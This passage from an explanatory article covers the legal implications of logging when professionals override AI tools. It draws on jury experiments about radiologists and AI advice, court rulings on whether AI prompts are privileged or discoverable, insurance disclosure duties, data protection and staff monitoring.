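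A firm's own logs could provide the same kind of information. The law firm could tell a court that a panel had judged its lawyers right in 42 of 60 overrides, and argue that disagreeing with the tool was therefore not careless in itself. The retailer's lawyers would answer that the panel worked for the firm, and would ask about the errors the panel missed.

### The value of an earlier opinion

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment that changed only the radiologist's routine. Its 282 participants read about the brain case in which the AI found the bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After the single read, 75% of participants (106 of 142)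 sided with the patient, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double read. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

This is an unexpected legal argument for recording a first view, which firms would otherwise want mainly to measure the tool's influence. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that the study did not explore why participants were more lenient. They may have given credit for effort, or seen the second opinion as less hasty. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double read would help when the AI misses the problem too.

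Recording a lawyer's first view could also hurt the lawyer's defense if a client sues. In 15 of the law firm's matters, the lawyer began with the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the tool's answer. The log would let a client prove this. Neither radiology experiment tested the effect of such evidence.

### Following or rejecting AI advice

Legal scholars once worried mainly about the opposite risk, that doctors would face liability for following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a representative sample of US adults in March 2020. Participants read a scenario in which an AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated,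 from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the test. The table shows the US ratings from both studies, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
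|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard | Reject | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accept | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Standard | Reject | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so the fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. Agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whether the dose was standard or unusual. The advantage seems to have shrunk, although the two studies recruited people through different companies.

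Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated a doctor who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Professional training therefore doesn't remove the preference for accepting, at least when the AI recommends normal practice.

### When it pays to follow the tool

All of these experiments begin after the patient has come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that the real legal risk has two parts:

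risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

In Bernstein and colleagues' brain case, participants blamed the radiologist 50% of the time when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken AI and 73% of the time when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct one. If those figures held in court, an override would have to cut the chance of harm by about a third before it lowered the radiologist's own legal risk, or by about a fifth in the lung case. An override that cut it by less would still help the patient but would increase the radiologist's legal risk, giving the radiologist a selfish reason to follow the AI.

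Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the result in Penn State's report: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects patients to undergo unnecessary tests as a consequence. Stremitzer, quoted in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, says doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

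The experiments may exaggerate the effect. Participants read a short text online, without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. They also saw no good written reason for the disagreement, whereas the retailer's lawyer could point to the minutes the tool lacked, a better defence than most of the fictional radiologists had. Most real claims settle, and in England a judge rather than a jury would decide the retailer's claim.

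### The risk of having no record

A firm that keeps no log avoids creating damaging entries, but it also loses the entries it could use to defend itself. Nobody could prove that the lawyer had read the minutes, and a court would have to rely on memories several years old.

Some records of AI use will exist even if a firm keeps no log. Utah State Bar's *Generative AI Privilege and Discovery* (2026) warns that each use of AI creates prompts, outputs and logs that an opponent may be able to demand, often without the organisation knowing about the use. A firm without its own log could be left with only a record on a vendor's server that contains the tool's warning but not the lawyer's reason for rejecting it.

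A party that doesn't keep its prompts may be unable to comply with a court order to disclose them. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a dispute over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, an assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select documents for the foundation's expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, to review. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the foundation told its opponent that no experimental prompts had been stored. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose all prompts that Oreskes or her team had used in producing her report. A district judge upheld the order in November, holding that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and gave the foundation until 18 December to comply, which it can't fully do if some of the prompts no longer exist.

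Deleting records after a complaint is more dangerous than never having created them. US federal courts can impose sanctions on a party that loses electronic records it had a duty to preserve. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party. A firm should therefore suspend routine deletion of a matter's records as soon as it expects a claim.

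### Are prompts and logs privileged?

Privilege lets someone withhold certain communications from an opponent or a court. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A separate doctrine protects "work product", which is material prepared for litigation.

The first major ruling on AI chats went against the user. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, considered about 31 documents recording conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to outline a defence, without any suggestion from his lawyers. Judge Rakoff refused privilege for three reasons:

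- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on them and disclose them to third parties.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any.

Sending the documents to the lawyers later did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because Heppner made them on his own initiative and they did not reveal the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have acted like a lawyer's agent if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use it. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that Heppner used a consumer version, so the conclusion about confidentiality might change under a business contract with stricter terms.

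Two other courts protected AI material in civil cases. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) summarises both. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court held that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. It reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court agreed that using AI doesn't automatically waive protection, but it ordered the claimant to name the AI tool.

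Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* don't conflict, because the results depend on whether a lawyer was involved and how confidential the platform was. That explains much of the difference but not all of it, since no lawyer directed the AI use in either case. The AI user in *Warner* was representing herself, which is why State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* reads the February rulings as protecting "at most, the self-represented". Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* notes that *Morgan* doesn't settle what happens when a company employee uses AI without a lawyer's direction.

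### What this means for an override log

Whether the firm can withhold the log depends on who wants to read it. In the dismissal case, the firm has a good argument that its lawyers' prompts, estimates and reasons are protected from disclosure to the former employee, since they reveal legal analysis for a client. If the retailer later sues the firm, the firm can't use attorney-client privilege to withhold the retailer's own file, because the privilege belongs to the retailer as the client.

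Advisers who are not lawyers have less protection. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants who give tax advice, and surveyors and financial advisers are in the same position. An opponent in a dispute can usually obtain their ordinary logs if the logs are relevant.

The routine that helps a firm get its log admitted as a business record in a US court also makes it harder to argue that the firm prepared the log for litigation. A firm can't have the same entry both admitted as a business record and protected as work product. It is sensible to keep the routine log factual and assume that an outsider will read it. If a complaint arrives, lawyers can direct a separate investigation, which has a better chance of protection.

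Hospitals have an additional protection for reviews of their own mistakes, and the law firm's panel has no equivalent. Almost every US state has a law that shields some records of medical peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work, and a 2005 federal law protects certain information that hospitals assemble for patient safety organisations. The protection generally covers the committee's analysis but not the patient's chart. If a doctor enters an override reason in the chart, the patient can still obtain it, while a committee's discussion of 50 such overrides may be protected. State laws differ, and federal courts have mostly declined to recognise a general peer-review privilege, so a hospital should decide where to store its dip samples before collecting them.

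### What professional indemnity insurers want

Professional indemnity insurance pays claims for negligent advice. John Netting of BareRock, which provides this cover to financial advisers, approves of using AI to check files. But in *Why low-cost AI still needs a human at the helm* (2026), he writes that no insurer will accept "AI checked it" as a defence. An insurer that takes this view will want evidence that a person checked the file, and a log entry naming that person and the document would provide it.

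Some insurers now ask on application forms which AI tools a firm uses, whether it has a written AI policy, and how staff review the outputs. Others have tried to avoid the risk altogether. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for some professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A firm should check its insurance for such wording, since even a perfect log won't provide cover for a claim the policy excludes.

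A log can also give the firm more to disclose. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, before a business buys or renews cover, it must tell the insurer every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A panel's finding that about 10% of accepted recommendations were wrong could well be material. Many policies also require the firm to report circumstances that may lead to a claim. If a dip sample reveals that a lawyer advised a client to give up a valid claim, the firm may have to notify its insurer promptly. English solicitors must also be open with the client when things go wrong. The firm should agree beforehand who will make these reports, because it could lose its cover if a reviewer records a finding but doesn't report it.

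### Client data in the log

An override log that records full inputs contains a second copy of the client's most sensitive papers. The retailer's entry includes a dismissal letter, and entries for other matters will include medical reports. Datenschutz-Notizen explains that logs often contain personal data, such as operators' names and what users typed, so the GDPR applies to them. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary, but a firm that expects a negligence claim wants to keep everything for years.

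The firm can avoid much of this conflict by storing less in the log. An entry can refer to "dismissal letter, version saved on 3 March" while the letter stays in the client's file, which already has access controls and a deletion date. To score the tool, the firm needs only the estimate, outcome, date, version and type of claim, and it can keep these after deleting the rest.

Confidentiality orders in litigation may restrict both the tool and the log. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes a ruling that barred the parties from putting each other's material into AI tools that lack secure, closed environments. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, a Kansas judge went further and held that giving an AI agent access to confidential files breached a confidentiality order. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says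 an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, let the agent read a folder of Airbnb's files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge found a breach because Tillman had not first certified in writing the required safeguards on deletion, access and security. A law firm whose tool reads client folders automatically could breach a similar order without anyone typing a prompt.

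The AI vendor may keep its own copy of the firm's records, for a period that depends on the vendor's settings. A firm should find out whether the vendor trains on its data, how long it keeps prompts, and whether deleting a conversation also deletes the backups. A court may override the vendor's deletion policy. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, and a narrower arrangement later replaced the order. The safest approach is to export what belongs in the log, store it under the firm's own control, and set the vendor's copy to expire as early as possible.

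### Monitoring staff

A log that names each lawyer and times each decision is also a record of staff performance. Datenschutz-Notizen gives the example of a bank whose logs show whether reviewers assess the AI's recommendations or approve them automatically. The bank can learn this only by monitoring its reviewers.

Under the ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, employers should have a clear purpose, tell staff what they collect, and choose the least intrusive method that achieves that purpose. A firm with a German office may need the works council's agreement before it introduces technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance there. Staff can also ask for copies of their own data, including reviewers' comments about them.

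The law firm could meet most of these concerns by publishing team figures, restricting access to individual ones, and deleting exact review times once the panel has finished with them. Individual figures wouldn't support a fair ranking anyway, because each lawyer handles only about 25 matters a year. Lawyers who expect the log to count against them at their next appraisal will also write entries that protect themselves, and the firm would then spend ten hours a year collecting reasons it can't use to find faults in the tool.
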